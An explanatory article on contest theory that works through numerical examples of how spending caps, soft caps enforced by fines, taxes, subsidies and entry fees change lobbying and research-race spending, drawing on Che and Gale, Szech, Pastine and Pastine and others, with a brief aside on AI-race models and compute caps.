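# Effort Caps, Taxes and Entry Fees as Tools for Limiting Contest Spending

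## Contests, and what caps, taxes and entry fees do to them

In economics, a contest is a rivalry in which each side spends resources to win a prize and the losers do not get their spending back. Elections, lawsuits, wars, patent races and lobbying campaigns are examples. People outside a contest often wish the rivals would spend less. Three tools meant to reduce spending are a cap, a tax and an entry fee. Each tool changes what the rivals expect of one another as well as what they pay, so its effect on total spending is hard to predict.

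The idea entered economics in 1967, when Gordon Tullock argued that the usual estimates of the harm from monopoly left out what rivals spend to obtain the monopoly, through patent suits, bribes and pressure for favourable laws. Alexander Graham Bell faced 600 lawsuits in securing the telephone patent, according to *An Introduction to Contests*, the opening chapter of a textbook on the subject. If rivals spend nearly as much as the monopoly is worth, most of the monopoly profit is also a loss to society. Anne Krueger made a related point in 1974 about domestic producers who press for tariffs, and called this rent-seeking.

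Lobbying is still the standard example of a contest. Che and Gale, in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, imagine a politician who has to award a government contract, a military base or a licence. The law forbids an open sale, so the politician gives the prize to whichever lobbyist spends more, and the loser does not get its contributions back. A research race works the same way. Two drug companies work on the same treatment, and only one gets the patent, but both have paid for their laboratories. However, the race may bring patients a drug sooner, while the lobbying may produce nothing except a decision the politician had to make anyway.

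Economists use the word "effort" for the money or other resources a contestant spends trying to win. Papers that borrow their models from auction theory call it a "bid".

### Two rules for picking the winner

Most of the theory rests on two simple models. In an all-pay auction, the contestant who puts in the most effort is certain to win, and no one recovers the effort they put in. In a lottery contest, more effort raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In the simplest form, a contestant's chance of winning equals their share of total effort, so a contestant who puts in 3 units against a single rival's 1 has a 75% chance.

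The lottery and the all-pay auction are closely related. Suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to its effort raised to some power. With efforts of 3 and 1, a power of one gives the larger spender a 75% chance, a power of two gives 90%, and a power of five gives more than 99%. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) point out in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that the lottery becomes the all-pay auction as the power grows without limit. The choice between the models is therefore a judgement about how decisive effort is. Political advertising looks more like a lottery, because a voter may ignore the better-funded party, while a contract that goes strictly to the best prototype looks more like an auction.

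Suppose two rivals know each other's value for the prize, which is 8 for the strong one and 2 for the weak one. How much will they spend?

Under the all-pay rule, no pair of fixed amounts is stable. If the weak side always spent 1, the strong side would spend slightly more and win every time. The weak side would then do better to spend nothing, the strong side would cut its own effort to almost nothing, and the weak side would gain by spending again. Each side must therefore choose its effort at random according to fixed probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium when neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone, and this contest has exactly one.

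Olszewski and Siegel (2016) work out the efforts for this pair in *Bid Caps in Contests*. The strong side picks its effort at random, with every level between 0 and 2 equally likely, for an average of 1. The weak side stays out with probability 3/4 and otherwise picks its effort the same way, so its average is 0.25. Expected total effort is 1.25.

The weak side often gives up because the strong side is willing to spend up to 2, the full value of the prize to the weak side, so the weak side gains nothing on average by competing. It competes only one time in four, just often enough to stop the strong side from winning with a token effort.

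Neither side can gain by changing its plan. If the weak side spends an amount *b* between 0 and 2, it beats the strong side with probability *b*/2. The prize is worth 2 to the weak side, so its expected winnings are *b*, and it breaks even on average whatever *b* is. If the strong side spends *b*, it wins with probability 3/4 + *b*/8. The prize is worth 8 to the strong side, so its expected winnings are 6 + *b*, which leaves 6 after subtracting its effort, again whatever *b* is. Overall, the strong side wins seven times in eight.

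In the lottery contest, neither side randomises. More effort always raises a contestant's chance of winning, and each side adds effort until the last unit is worth just what it costs. Corchón's *The theory of contests* derives the general formula, which gives efforts of 1.28 and 0.32 for values of 8 and 2, a total of 1.6. These figures can be checked, because at the margin a unit of effort raises a contestant's chance by the rival's effort divided by the square of total effort. For the strong side that is 0.32/2.56, or one eighth, and one eighth of a prize of 8 is 1. For the weak side it is 1.28/2.56, or one half, and half of a prize of 2 is also 1, so for both sides the last unit of effort is worth its cost of 1.

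| Values 8 and 2, no cap, tax or fee | All-pay auction | Lottery contest |
|---|---|---|
| Strong side's average effort | 1 | 1.28 |
| Weak side's average effort | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Total effort | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Strong side's chance of winning | 87.5% | 80% |
| Strong side's expected gain, after effort | 6 | 5.12 |
| Weak side's expected gain, after effort | 0 | 0.08 |

When rivals value the prize equally, the all-pay rule produces more spending than the lottery. If both valued it at 2, they would spend 2 in total under the all-pay rule and 1 in the lottery. The lottery produces more spending once the strong side's value is more than 1 + √2, or about 2.4, times the weak side's. In *Contest effort*, Mealem and Nitzan credit this result to Fang. They attribute it to the intensity of competition, which depends much more on how evenly matched the rivals are in an all-pay auction than in a lottery.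 At a ratio of four to one, the all-pay rule discourages the weak side enough to bring total spending below the lottery's.

Baye and colleagues show that a difference in ability works the same way as a difference in how much the rivals value the prize. Suppose both value the prize at 8, but the weak rival pays 4 for each unit of effort and the strong one pays 1. Dividing the weak rival's value and cost by 4 changes none of its choices, so it behaves like a rival that values the prize at 2 and pays 1 per unit. The weak rival's actual spending in money is still four times its effort.

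### What each instrument acts on

A cap sets a maximum level of effort, and under a rigid cap nobody can exceed it at any price. The American rules that Che and Gale had in mind were rigid on paper. A political action committee, an organisation that collects and distributes campaign money, could give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, and an individual could give at most $1,000. In practice the rules were less strict, because money could go to the parties instead. A soft cap lets a contestant legally exceed the limit by paying a fine or bearing some other extra cost. Olszewski and Siegel call this a flexible cap and define it broadly enough to cover any rule that makes effort more costly, at some levels or at all of them.

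By that definition, no sharp line separates a soft cap from a tax, which raises the price of effort. Under a 50% tax, an effort of 1 costs the contestant 1.5. A tax doesn't prohibit any level of effort, so a contestant who wants the prize badly enough can still outspend everyone. A subsidy is a negative tax and lowers the price of effort.

An entry fee affects the decision to compete. It is a fixed payment for the right to take part, regardless of how much the contestant then spends. Once paid, it gives the contestant no reason to spend less in the contest itself. In the lottery above, the weak side expects to gain just 0.08, so a fee of 0.10 would keep it out if it expected the strong side to enter. In the all-pay auction, the weak side expects to gain nothing, so any fee would keep it out under the same condition.

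### Four ways to keep score

Whether an instrument works depends on the measure used. The most common measure is total effort (1.25 or 1.6 in the examples). Contestants, however, care about their outlay, which is their effort plus any tax, fine or fee. Total effort and total outlay can move in opposite directions.

An entry fee can reduce effort in a contest while raising contestants' total outlay. In Corchón's treatment of free entry, people can join a lottery contest or do ordinary productive work, and they keep joining until the contest pays no better than the work. Suppose the prize is worth 8 to everyone and ordinary work pays 0.5. Four people then compete, each spends 1.5, and total effort is 6. With an entry fee of 1.5, only two people compete, each spends 2 on effort, and total effort falls to 4. But they also pay 3 in fees, so total outlay rises from 6 to 7. The fee therefore doesn't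 make the contest cheaper for contestants, but it is still an improvement for someone who regards effort as waste, because the organiser can use the fees and two people return to productive work.

A contest can also waste value by giving the prize to the side that values it less. Suppose the prize is worth 8 to the strong side and 2 to the weak side, and those private values match its value to society. Every win by the weak side then loses 6. Che and Gale keep this loss separate from the spending, and they point out that a cap can make it worse by giving the weak side a better chance. They also caution that private values may not match social ones. When a corporation lobbies against consumers, for example, each consumer is tempted to let the others pay, so the consumers' side fights as though it cared less than it does. A rule that helps the apparently weaker side may then help the side that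 values the prize more.

Finally, a contest can help or harm people who are not in it. Corchón concludes that a planner who cared about social welfare would stop many fights over monopoly rights but might subsidise a research contest, because the effort there produces something useful. The same cut in total effort is therefore good in the first case but may be harmful in the second.

Economic models of AI development describe it as a contest of this kind, in which harm to outsiders is prominent. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) called the race to build an AI with general human-level ability an all-pay contest, since every team pays for its research and one team takes the prize, although the chances of winning in its model follow a lottery-type rule. In the leading example of *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms split profits by a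 similar rule, while each advance raises the risk of a disaster that ends those profits for good. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), companies compete to arrive first, and each bears only part of the danger its own speed adds. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so spending more on winning leaves less for safety. Proposals to limit training compute, the arithmetic that goes into building a model, or to tax AI spending would apply caps and taxes to this contest.

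Much of the theory judges a rule by whether it raises spending, so readers who want to reduce spending often have to reverse its conclusions about which rules work. Mealem and Nitzan describe two traditions with opposite aims. Work on rent-seeking treats effort as waste to be minimised, while work on contest design often takes the side of an organiser who profits from effort and wants more. The second tradition has shaped the vocabulary, so total effort is called "revenue", the politician is "the seller", and a rule that lowers spending is a failure. For example, Olszewski and Siegel conclude that soft caps are "an ineffective tool for increasing revenue" in very large contests, which a regulator who wants less spending can take as encouragement.

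Results about raising effort must be reversed with care when the goal is to limit spending. A proof that no cap can raise effort does not show how far a given cap would lower it, and revenue in the sense of bids differs from the revenue a tax brings in. Reversing results is still a useful habit to learn early, because the best-known result in the field is good news only for the person collecting the money. Che and Gale found that a limit on what each lobbyist may spend can increase what the lobbyists spend in total.

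## How a cap can raise spending between unequal rivals

Che and Gale's 1998 proof assumes only an all-pay auction between two lobbyists who know each other's values, and a rigid cap, *m*. If both spend the same amount, each has an even chance of winning. Ties matter a great deal when both rivals may spend exactly *m*, but they hardly matter without a cap, because two rivals who choose at random from a continuous range almost never pick the same amount.

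If the prize is worth 8 to the strong side and 2 to the weak side, a cap above 2 changes nothing, because neither side would spend more than 2 without it. If the cap is below 2, the outcome depends on whether it is above or below 1, which is half the prize's value to the weak side.

### Caps between 1 and 2

Suppose a cap of 1.5 is imposed on a contest in which each side would otherwise sometimes spend between 1.5 and 2. The cap rules out those higher efforts, but it also raises some lower ones, so total spending need not fall. Under the cap, nobody can beat an effort of 1.5. A contestant who spends 1.4 loses to a rival at the cap, but spending another 0.1 would give an even chance against that rival. Contestants who would have spent a little less than 1.5 therefore spend 1.5 instead.

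Che and Gale show that neither side spends an amount between 2*m* − 2 and the cap *m*, so with a cap of 1.5, each side spends either 1.5 or an amount from 0 to 1. Olszewski and Siegel give the probabilities. The strong side spends 1.5 half the time and otherwise picks an amount at random between 0 and 1. The weak side stays out three times in four, as before, spends 1.5 one time in eight, and picks an amount at random between 0 and 1 the remaining one time in eight.

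The strong side's average effort is half of 1.5 plus half of 0.5, or 1. The weak side's average is an eighth of 1.5 plus an eighth of 0.5, or 0.25. Total effort is 1.25, the same as without the cap.

The weak side avoids the gap between 1 and 1.5 because any effort there loses on average. An effort of 1 beats the strong side half the time, and half of a prize worth 2 just covers the cost. An effort of 1.2 also wins only half the time, so it loses 0.2 on average. An effort of 1.5 wins outright half the time and ties otherwise. Since the weak side wins half the ties, it wins three times in four and breaks even again. The strong side expects a gain of 6 from an effort of either 1 or 1.5, the same as without a cap.

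A cap between 1 and 2 does not change average spending, expected gains or the odds of winning. A cap of 1.5, for example, lowers the largest sums from 2 to 1.5, so a regulator who watched only those sums might conclude that the cap had worked.

### Caps below 1

If the cap is lowered to 0.9 and the strong side spends that much, the weak side can match it and win half the time. Half of a prize worth 2 is 1, so after spending 0.9 the weak side has an expected gain of 0.1. It no longer stays out, because it can now expect a gain, which it never could without a cap.

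Without a cap, the strong side would respond by spending a little more, but the cap prevents this. The strong side can either stay at 0.9 and win half the time, for an expected gain of 4 − 0.9 = 3.1, or spend less and lose for certain. Both sides therefore spend 0.9 every time. Total effort is 1.8, 44% more than without the cap.

Most of the change comes from the weak side, whose average effort rises from 0.25 to 0.9, while the strong side's falls only from 1 to 0.9. The cap applies equally to both, but it handicaps the strong side, because only the strong side had much reason to spend more than the cap allows. Che and Gale point out that an equal limit can replace an explicit handicap on favourites.

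The same reasoning holds for any cap below 1, so total effort is 2*m*. This exceeds 1.25 whenever the cap is above 0.625, and it approaches 2 as the cap approaches 1. At exactly 1, the weak side breaks even whether it matches the strong side or stays out, so the theory doesn't determine which it does. The strong side always spends 1 and the weak side may match it between a quarter and all of the time, so average total effort can be anything from 1.25 to 2.

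Write *v*₁ for the strong side's value and *v*₂ for the weak side's. Total effort without a cap is (*v*₂/2)(1 + *v*₂/*v*₁), and under a tight cap it is 2*m*, so a cap raises spending when

(*v*₂/4)(1 + *v*₂/*v*₁) < *m* < *v*₂/2.

The range of caps that raise spending widens as the rivals become more unequal. If the strong side's value were enormous, any cap between about a quarter and a half of the weak side's value would raise spending, and the highest of those caps would nearly double it. With values of 3 and 2, the range runs only from 0.83 to 1. When both sides value the prize at 2, the range vanishes, because equal rivals already spend 2 between them without a cap, and two efforts below 1 add up to less than 2.

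Only a very low cap reduces total spending. Without a cap, each side's effort can reach 2. The total doesn't fall until the cap is below a third of that, and halving the total takes a cap of about 0.31.

### The prize goes to the weak side more often

Any cap below 1, including one low enough to reduce spending, lowers the strong side's chance of winning from 87.5% to 50%. The prize's average value to the winner therefore falls from 7.25 to 5. With a cap of 0.9, the two sides' combined expected gain falls from 6 to 3.2. Extra effort accounts for 0.55 of that drop, and the weak side winning more often accounts for the other 2.25.

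Some of the spending may not be a loss to society, since a campaign contribution is money that the politician receives. Che and Gale allow for this by supposing that only a fraction of each dollar is wasted. But even if all of it is wasted, the case for a tight cap is weak here. Prize value minus effort is 6 without a cap, and 5 − 2*m* with a cap below 1. So even a cap that brought spending almost to zero would leave the two sides worse off overall. With all effort wasted, a tight cap can come out ahead only if the strong side's value is less than three times the weak side's. (All this assumes that the prize is worth as much to society as to the side that wins it.)

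Extra contestants can make the problem worse. Without a cap, only the two who value the prize most spend anything. Suppose a third contestant values it at 1.8. With a cap of 0.55, all three can spend the full amount and still expect a gain, because even the third contestant's one-in-three chance of winning is worth 0.6. Total spending is then 1.65, whereas the same cap would have reduced it to 1.1 with only the first two contestants.

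Rivals can bunch at the cap even when costs do not rise in proportion to effort. *The tripartite auction folk theorem* (Levine, Mattozzi and Modica, 2024) proves for a much wider class of costs that both sides spend exactly the cap if doing so costs each side less than half the value it places on the prize. Whether this raises total spending still depends on what they would have spent without the cap.

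Che and Gale thought their argument might also apply to research, where a limit on each firm's spending could raise total spending and lead to an invention sooner. They were more cautious about elections. Spending on congressional races had doubled since the United States limited campaign contributions, which fits the model, but other things had also changed in those years, and donors had found indirect ways to give.

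### Who wins a tie

Under a tight cap every contest ends in a tie, so the rule for breaking ties decides who wins. Che and Gale assumed the equivalent of a coin toss. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, lets the organiser choose any odds. Sports organisers already make such choices. When Szech wrote, if two weightlifters lifted the same weight, the lighter one won.

Both sides spend exactly the cap as long as each side's chance of winning a tie, multiplied by its value for the prize, is more than the cap. If a coin toss breaks ties, the weak side will spend up to 1 and the strong side up to 4. An organiser who wants more effort should therefore give the weak side better odds in a tie and then raise the cap. The best odds let the strong side win a share *v*₂/(*v*₁ + *v*₂) of ties, which is one in five for our pair. The strong side will then spend up to a fifth of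 8 and the weak side up to four fifths of 2, both of which equal 1.6. A cap of 1.6 produces total effort of 3.2, more than two and a half times the total without a cap, and neither side gains anything on average.

Szech also considers a simpler rule, under which the weak side wins every tie. The best cap for raising effort is then 2, the most either side would spend without a cap. This cap still matters because it stops the strong side from spending 2.01, so the weak side can guarantee itself the prize by spending 2. In the equilibrium with the most effort, the weak side does this three times in four, as often as it would have stayed out without a cap, and total effort is 2.75.

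If the strong side wins every tie, any cap below 2 reduces spending instead of raising it. The strong side cuts its highest efforts down to the cap and otherwise behaves as before. The weak side gains nothing by matching the strong side at the cap, so it stays out more often.

Szech's formulas give these results for values of 8 and 2:

| Who wins a tie | Total effort, no cap | Cap of 1.5 | Cap of 0.9 | Cap of 0.5 | Strong side's chance of winning, cap of 0.9 |
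|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Strong side, one time in five | 1.25 | 3.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 20% |
| Always the weak side | 1.25 | 1.92 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 2.5% |
| Always the strong side | 1.25 | 1.08 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 97.5% |

A cap of 0.9 raises spending by 44% if a coin flip decides ties and lowers it by 40% if the strong side wins them. Giving every tie to the weak side also lowers spending, because the strong side then often gives up. Both sides often spend the full amount allowed only when each has a reasonable chance of winning at that level.

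In this model, a regulator who wants less spending seems to do best by awarding ties to the strong side, which also leaves the prize with the side that values it more. This rule would be hard to defend in public, though, and the regulator would first have to know which side is strong.

### A judge who prefers one side

Politicians usually prefer one of the two policies on offer. *Politician preferences, law-abiding lobbyists and caps on political contributions* (Pastine and Pastine, 2009) measures that preference in money. If the politician favours the weak side by 0.5, for example, the strong side has to outspend it by more than 0.5 to win.

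Even a tiny preference by the politician for one side stops the rivals from bunching at the cap. If the preference gives the weak side an advantage worth 0.5 units of effort, that side can be sure of winning with an effort just above the cap minus 0.5, because the strong side can't exceed the cap. The cap therefore restricts only the lobbyist the politician likes less. Tightening it makes that lobbyist compete less, so the favourite can reduce its effort too. Pastine and Pastine prove that tightening a binding cap always lowers expected total effort, whichever side the politician prefers.

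Introducing a cap where there was none is riskier. In the example, total effort without a cap is 1.75, and the strong side can always win by spending slightly more than 2.5, the weak side's value plus the politician's preference. A cap just below 2.5 removes that option and gives the weak side a sure way to win, so total effort jumps to about 3.1. Total effort then falls as the cap tightens, dropping below the uncapped level of 1.75 at a cap of about 1.73 and reaching about 0.5 at a cap of 0.9. With a cap of 0.5 or less, nobody spends anything because the strong side can't overcome the politician's preference.

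A cap can raise total spending only if the politician favours the weak side by no more than the difference between the two sides' values (6 in this case).

In Che and Gale's model, where the politician has no preference, fairly tight caps raise spending, so tightening a loose cap can backfire. If the politician has even a slight preference, loose caps are the ones that raise spending, and further tightening always reduces it. The second model seems the safer guide for lobbying, because exact indifference is a special case and nearly all the studies of congressional votes that Pastine and Pastine cite find that a politician's own position matters. It assumes, though, that both lobbyists know how strong the preference is.

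Pastine and Pastine also question whether total spending is the right measure, and would rather look at how often money changes the decision. In the example, the strong side wins 87.5% of the time without a cap, each time against the politician's own preference. With a cap just below 2.5, lobbyists spend far more in total, but the strong side wins less than 19% of the time, so the politician's own preference prevails much more often.

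Their model also affects how to read donation records. One survey they discuss found only 4% of contributions from political action committees at or near the legal limit and concluded that the limit was not constraining donors. In Che and Gale's model, all lobbyists facing a tight cap would be at the limit. But when the politician has a preference, few contributions reach the limit even when it is severe, so the 4% figure doesn't show that the cap had no effect.

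### Contests in two rounds

When rivals meet more than once, a cap in one round changes what they do in other rounds. *Caps in Sequential Contests* (Megidish and Sela, 2010) studies two contestants who compete for one prize and then for a second, identical one. A second prize is worth no more to a contestant than the first.

Suppose the strong side values a first prize at 8 and a second at 4, while the weak side values them at 2 and 1. If the strong side wins round one, it gets a prize worth 8 and expects to gain another 2 in round two, for a total of 10. If it loses, it expects to gain 7 in round two, where the prize is worth 8 to it and only 1 to its rival. Winning round one is therefore worth 3 to the strong side. It is worth 2 to the weak side, which expects no gain from round two either way. The first round is therefore a contest between values of 3 and 2, which is much closer than one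 between 8 and 2.

Without a cap, the two sides together spend an average of 1.67 in round one and 1.19 in round two. Capping each side's first-round effort just below 1, which is half of what winning that round is worth to the weak side, raises their combined effort in that round to about 2. Second-round effort falls to 1.03 because the weak side now wins round one more often, and when it does, the second round is very lopsided. Total effort still rises, but only by about 6%, from 2.85 to 3.03.

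Megidish and Sela prove that a first-round cap set this way raises the total unless winning the round is worth the same to both sides, in which case the total doesn't change. A cap in the second round alone has an ambiguous effect. It can raise effort in that round, but it also changes how much winning the first round is worth, so first-round effort may fall.

### Conditions for a cap to raise spending

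- The side that puts in more effort wins for certain. In contests with an element of luck, having no cap at all produces the most effort, as Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, found.
- One rival is stronger, and both know this in advance. If rivals look alike beforehand, know only their own values and have costs that rise in proportion to effort, a cap doesn't raise average effort, according to Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela (2002), in *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*.
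- There are only a few contestants. Olszewski and Siegel show that every binding rigid cap lowers total effort in a large enough all-pay auction.
- Nobody can pay to exceed the cap. A soft cap always lowers effort in Che and Gale's original setting, although Che and Gale later argued that spending may rise again if the rivals' costs differ.
- The cap is in the right range. With coin-toss ties, it must be below half of the weak side's value, but high enough that two efforts at the cap add up to more than the rivals would have spent without it.
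- The strong side has no guaranteed advantage at the cap, either from the tie-breaking rule or from the judge's preference.

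## Taxes, fines and subsidies on effort

A tax on effort, unlike a rigid cap, never stops the strong side from outspending the weak side. In both basic models, an equal tax on both sides lowers effort without changing who wins or how much the contestants spend on effort and tax combined.

### A uniform tax

With a tax on effort at rate *t*, a contestant who exerts effort *x* has a total outlay of (1 + *t*)*x*. Both sides pay the same rate, so the side with the larger outlay also has the larger effort and wins the all-pay auction. Each side therefore chooses its outlay just as it chose its effort before the tax, so effort falls to 1/(1 + *t*) of its old level. The same is true of the lottery, because a contestant's share of total effort equals its share of total outlay.

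When the two sides value the prize at 8 and 2, a 25% tax on effort lowers total effort in the all-pay auction from 1.25 to 1.00 and raises 0.25 in revenue. In the lottery, total effort falls from 1.60 to 1.28 and the tax raises 0.32. The strong side still wins 87.5% of the time in the auction and 80% in the lottery, and neither side's expected gain changes.

The government thus collects money at no cost to the contestants. In *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, Glazer and Konrad (1999) worked out when taxes on lobbying firms raise revenue without reducing the firms' profits.

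A tax on effort compares well with a rigid cap for a regulator who wants less effort. Halving effort in the all-pay auction takes either a cap of about 0.31 or a tax of 100%. Under the cap, the weak side wins half the time, and the prize's value minus effort is 4.38. Under the tax, the strong side wins as often as before, so the prize's value minus effort is higher, at 6.63, including 0.63 in tax revenue.

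A subsidy has the opposite effect. Chowdhury, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal reimbursement schemes in contests*, show that if an outsider pays a fixed share of both sides' effort in a lottery, effort rises but the contestants' own spending doesn't change. A 20% subsidy raises effort from 1.6 to 2, and the outsider pays the extra 0.4.

Taxing profits is a weaker way to reduce effort. If the government took a quarter of every gain and refunded a quarter of every loss, all payoffs would shrink in proportion and nobody would change their effort. A more realistic tax would give losers no refund. Minchuk and Sela (2024), in *Carrots and sticks*, study such a tax in an all-pay auction with private information, where contestants know their own values but not their rivals'. Only the winner pays it, on the value of the prize minus their effort.

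Their formulas can be applied to two contestants whose values for the prize are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A 25% tax on effort lowers average effort by 20%, as it would if the values were known. A 25% tax on the winner's profit lowers average effort by only about 7% but raises more revenue (0.108, against 0.067 from the effort tax). Under the profit tax, a contestant with a value close to 1 hardly changes its effort, because it is almost sure to win and can then deduct that effort from its taxable profit. A contestant with a low value cuts its effort by nearly 25%, because it usually loses and can deduct nothing.

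These results assume that costs rise in proportion to effort. Minchuk and Sela cite work by Runkel and by Ritz in which a policy that raises everyone's costs can increase total effort.

### Caps enforced by fines

Many caps that look rigid are enforced by something close to a tax. Ehud Barak won the 1999 Israeli election, and his party later paid a fine of $3.2 million for breaking the spending cap and raising $1.2 million illegally. American baseball teams that exceed the league's salary limit pay a "luxury tax" in proportion to the excess. *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment* (Kaplan and Wettstein, 2006) uses these examples to argue that the rigid cap Che and Gale analysed is unusual.

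They study soft caps instead, allowing any cost of effort that rises continuously and is the same for both sides. The argument about outlays still applies, so the strong side's average outlay is *v*₂/2 and the weak side's is *v*₂²/(2*v*₁), whatever the fine. For our pair these are still 1 and 0.25, and the strong side still wins seven times in eight. Effort falls because fines take up part of the outlay.

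With a cap of 0.9 and a fine of three times any excess, the most that either side will spend on effort falls from 2 to 1.175, the point at which effort and fine together cost 2. Total effort falls from 1.25 to 0.97, and fines make up the difference of 0.28. A rigid cap at the same level would raise total effort to 1.8.

A very steep fine works differently from a rigid cap. At 1,000 per unit of excess, neither side would spend more than about 0.901, but the strong side could still outspend a rival at 0.9 by adding 0.0005 of effort and paying 0.50 in fines. The two sides would go on competing within that narrow range, and the weak side would still stay out three times in four. As the fine grows without limit, total effort approaches 0.87, less than half the total under a rigid cap.

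The result changes if the penalty starts with a jump, such as a fixed fine of 5 for any excess. If both sides spend 0.9, the strong side expects to gain 3.1. Going over the cap would win it the prize but leave it with at most 2.1, so it stays at 0.9. The outcome is then the same as under a rigid cap. A steep fine may also work like a rigid cap if the judge can't see tiny differences in effort, because a side would have to incur a large fine to gain a visible lead.

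Although the contestants neither gain nor lose from a fine, other people may. Kaplan and Wettstein point out that whoever receives the spending, such as a politician, gets less. The public may gain if the government puts the fines to better use. But nobody collects a penalty that isn't money, such as a ban from future competitions, so it may replace useful effort with a loss that benefits no one.

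### When the rivals' costs differ

In their reply to Kaplan and Wettstein, also published in 2006, Che and Gale accept this result for rivals with equal costs, but then consider a case where one lobbyist finds it easier to raise money than the other. They find that, in general, total outlay rises whenever a rule narrows the strong side's cost advantage, so the effect of a soft cap depends on the kind of penalty.

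Monetary fines leave total outlay unchanged. A lobbyist who has trouble raising money for contributions has just as much trouble raising it for fines, so the stronger side keeps its full advantage.

Prison is different because it may be equally unpleasant for a good fund-raiser and a bad one. In an example where both sides value the prize at 8, and each unit of effort costs the strong side 1 and the weak side 4, total effort without a cap is 1.25 and total outlay is 2. If exceeding a cap of 1 brings a risk of prison that both sides regard as costing 3 per unit of excess, each unit above the cap costs the strong side 4 and the weak side 7. The strong side's cost advantage on those units is less than two to one, down from four to one, and the weak side stays out 59% of the time instead of 75%. By Che and Gale's formulas, total outlay (counting the risk of prison) rises from 2 to 3.29, and total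 effort rises slightly, to 1.32.

A cap that covers money but not other kinds of effort can also raise total outlay. This can happen if the better fund-raiser relies more on money, so that the cap binds only that side.

The two papers' results are compatible because each holds under its own assumptions. They suggest that a regulator who wants less spending would do better with monetary fines than with criminal penalties, at least where the rivals differ mainly in how easily they raise money.

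### When the judge has a favourite

A politician's preference for one side also changes how fines work. Pastine and Pastine (2009), in *Caps on Political Contributions, Monetary Penalties and Politician Preferences*, consider American contribution limits, where the law sets fines of at least three times the amount involved and at most the greater of $50,000 and ten times that amount. From 2003 to 2008, the Federal Election Commission imposed penalties totaling $18.6 million in 600 cases.

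The last three columns give the figures from Pastine and Pastine's model for a fine of three times the excess, with certain detection and a politician who again favours the weak side by 0.5.

| Cap, with a fine of three times the excess | Effort, no favourite | Outlay, no favourite | Effort, weak side favoured | Outlay, weak side favoured | Strong side's chance of winning, weak side favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
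| None | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.08 | 2.27 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 1.59 | 2.88 | 81% |
| 0 (a ban) | 0.31 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 3.25 | 87.5% |

With a cap of 2, only the strong side ever pays a fine. It needs an effort of 2.5 to be sure of winning, and this now costs it 4. The fine reduces its advantage, so the weak side competes harder and total effort rises. Under tighter caps, both sides may pay fines, and total effort falls. But outlay keeps rising because the strong side must pay more and more to overcome the politician's preference. Under a ban, the effort of 0.5 it needs to draw level costs 2 instead of 0.5, which accounts for the entire increase in outlay from 1.75 to 3.25.

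A ban enforced by a fine proportional to effort is a tax, here at a rate of 300%. A uniform tax is therefore neutral only if the judge is impartial and the contestants have equal costs.

In this example, money overrides the politician's own preference least often when the cap is 2. The strong side wins as often under a complete ban as it does with no limit. Pastine and Pastine prove that whenever a ban can't stop all contributions, some cap above zero does better than the ban by this measure.

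### Where the revenue goes

The discussion so far has assumed that the government keeps the revenue. If the government returns the money to the contestants, the effect on effort depends on which of them receive it.

In the simple lottery, adding all the tax revenue to the winner's prize cancels the effect of the tax. If total effort is *X*, the revenue is *tX*. A contestant who spends *x* wins with probability *x*/*X*, so its expected share of the revenue is (*x*/*X*) × *tX* = *tx*, which is the tax it paid. Each contestant's expected payoff is therefore the same as without the tax, and total effort stays at 1.6.

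Chung (1996), in *Rent-Seeking Contest When the Prize Increases with Aggregate Efforts*, studied the more general case of a prize that grows as the contestants spend more. Each contestant's effort then benefits its rivals too, but Chung found that contestants still spend a wasteful amount.

An equal rebate preserves part of the tax's effect. With two contestants, each gets back half of its own tax and half of its rival's. Neither contestant can influence what its rival pays, so the tax works as if the rate were *t*/2. A 25% tax then cuts effort in the lottery from 1.60 to 1.42. With *n* contestants, each gets back 1/*n* of its own tax, so the effective rate is *t*(1 − 1/*n*), which is close to the full rate in a large contest.

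The contestants also end up better off. They get all the revenue back, so their combined outlay falls by the same amount as their effort, 0.18. Most of the benefit goes to the weak side, which pays less tax but gets the same rebate. Its expected gain rises from 0.08 to 0.22, and the strong side's rises from 5.12 to 5.16.

### Taxing one side more than the other

A tax on only one contestant can raise or lower total effort. Suppose the strong side alone pays a 100% tax on effort. Each unit of effort then costs it twice as much, so it competes as if the prize were worth 4 to it. In the all-pay auction, the weak side takes part more often and total effort rises from 1.25 to 1.5. In the lottery, total effort falls from 1.6 to 1.33 because the strong side cuts its effort by more than the weak side adds. Total outlay, including the tax, rises in both cases, to 2.5 in the auction and 2.22 in the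 lottery.

Taxing only the weak side at 100% saves more money. In the all-pay auction, it cuts total effort to 0.56 and total outlay to 0.63, and the strong side wins almost 94% of the time. Such a tax is obviously unfair, and it could do harm if the apparently weak side has more to offer society than its private value suggests.

A designer who wants more effort can tax the strong side's prize and use the revenue to enlarge the weak side's. In *Equity and Effectiveness of Optimal Taxation in Contests under an All-Pay Auction*, Mealem and Nitzan (2012) require the tax and subsidy to balance on average. In the all-pay auction, the scheme that produces the most effort makes the prize worth the same to both sides. For our pair, the designer takes 3 from the strong side's prize and adds 3 to the weak side's, so both compete for a prize worth 5. Total effort rises from 1.25 to 5, well above the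 total under any cap in the previous section.

In a lottery, the best such scheme narrows the gap between the contestants' prize values without closing it. For example, if they value the prize at 8 and 2, the best scheme changes those values to about 6.05 and 4.58 and produces total effort of 2.61. Equal prizes of 5 would produce slightly less, 2.5. Mealem and Nitzan (2012), in *Differential Prize Taxation and Structural Discrimination in Contests*, found that a designer can often raise effort in a lottery further by also giving one side's effort extra weight.

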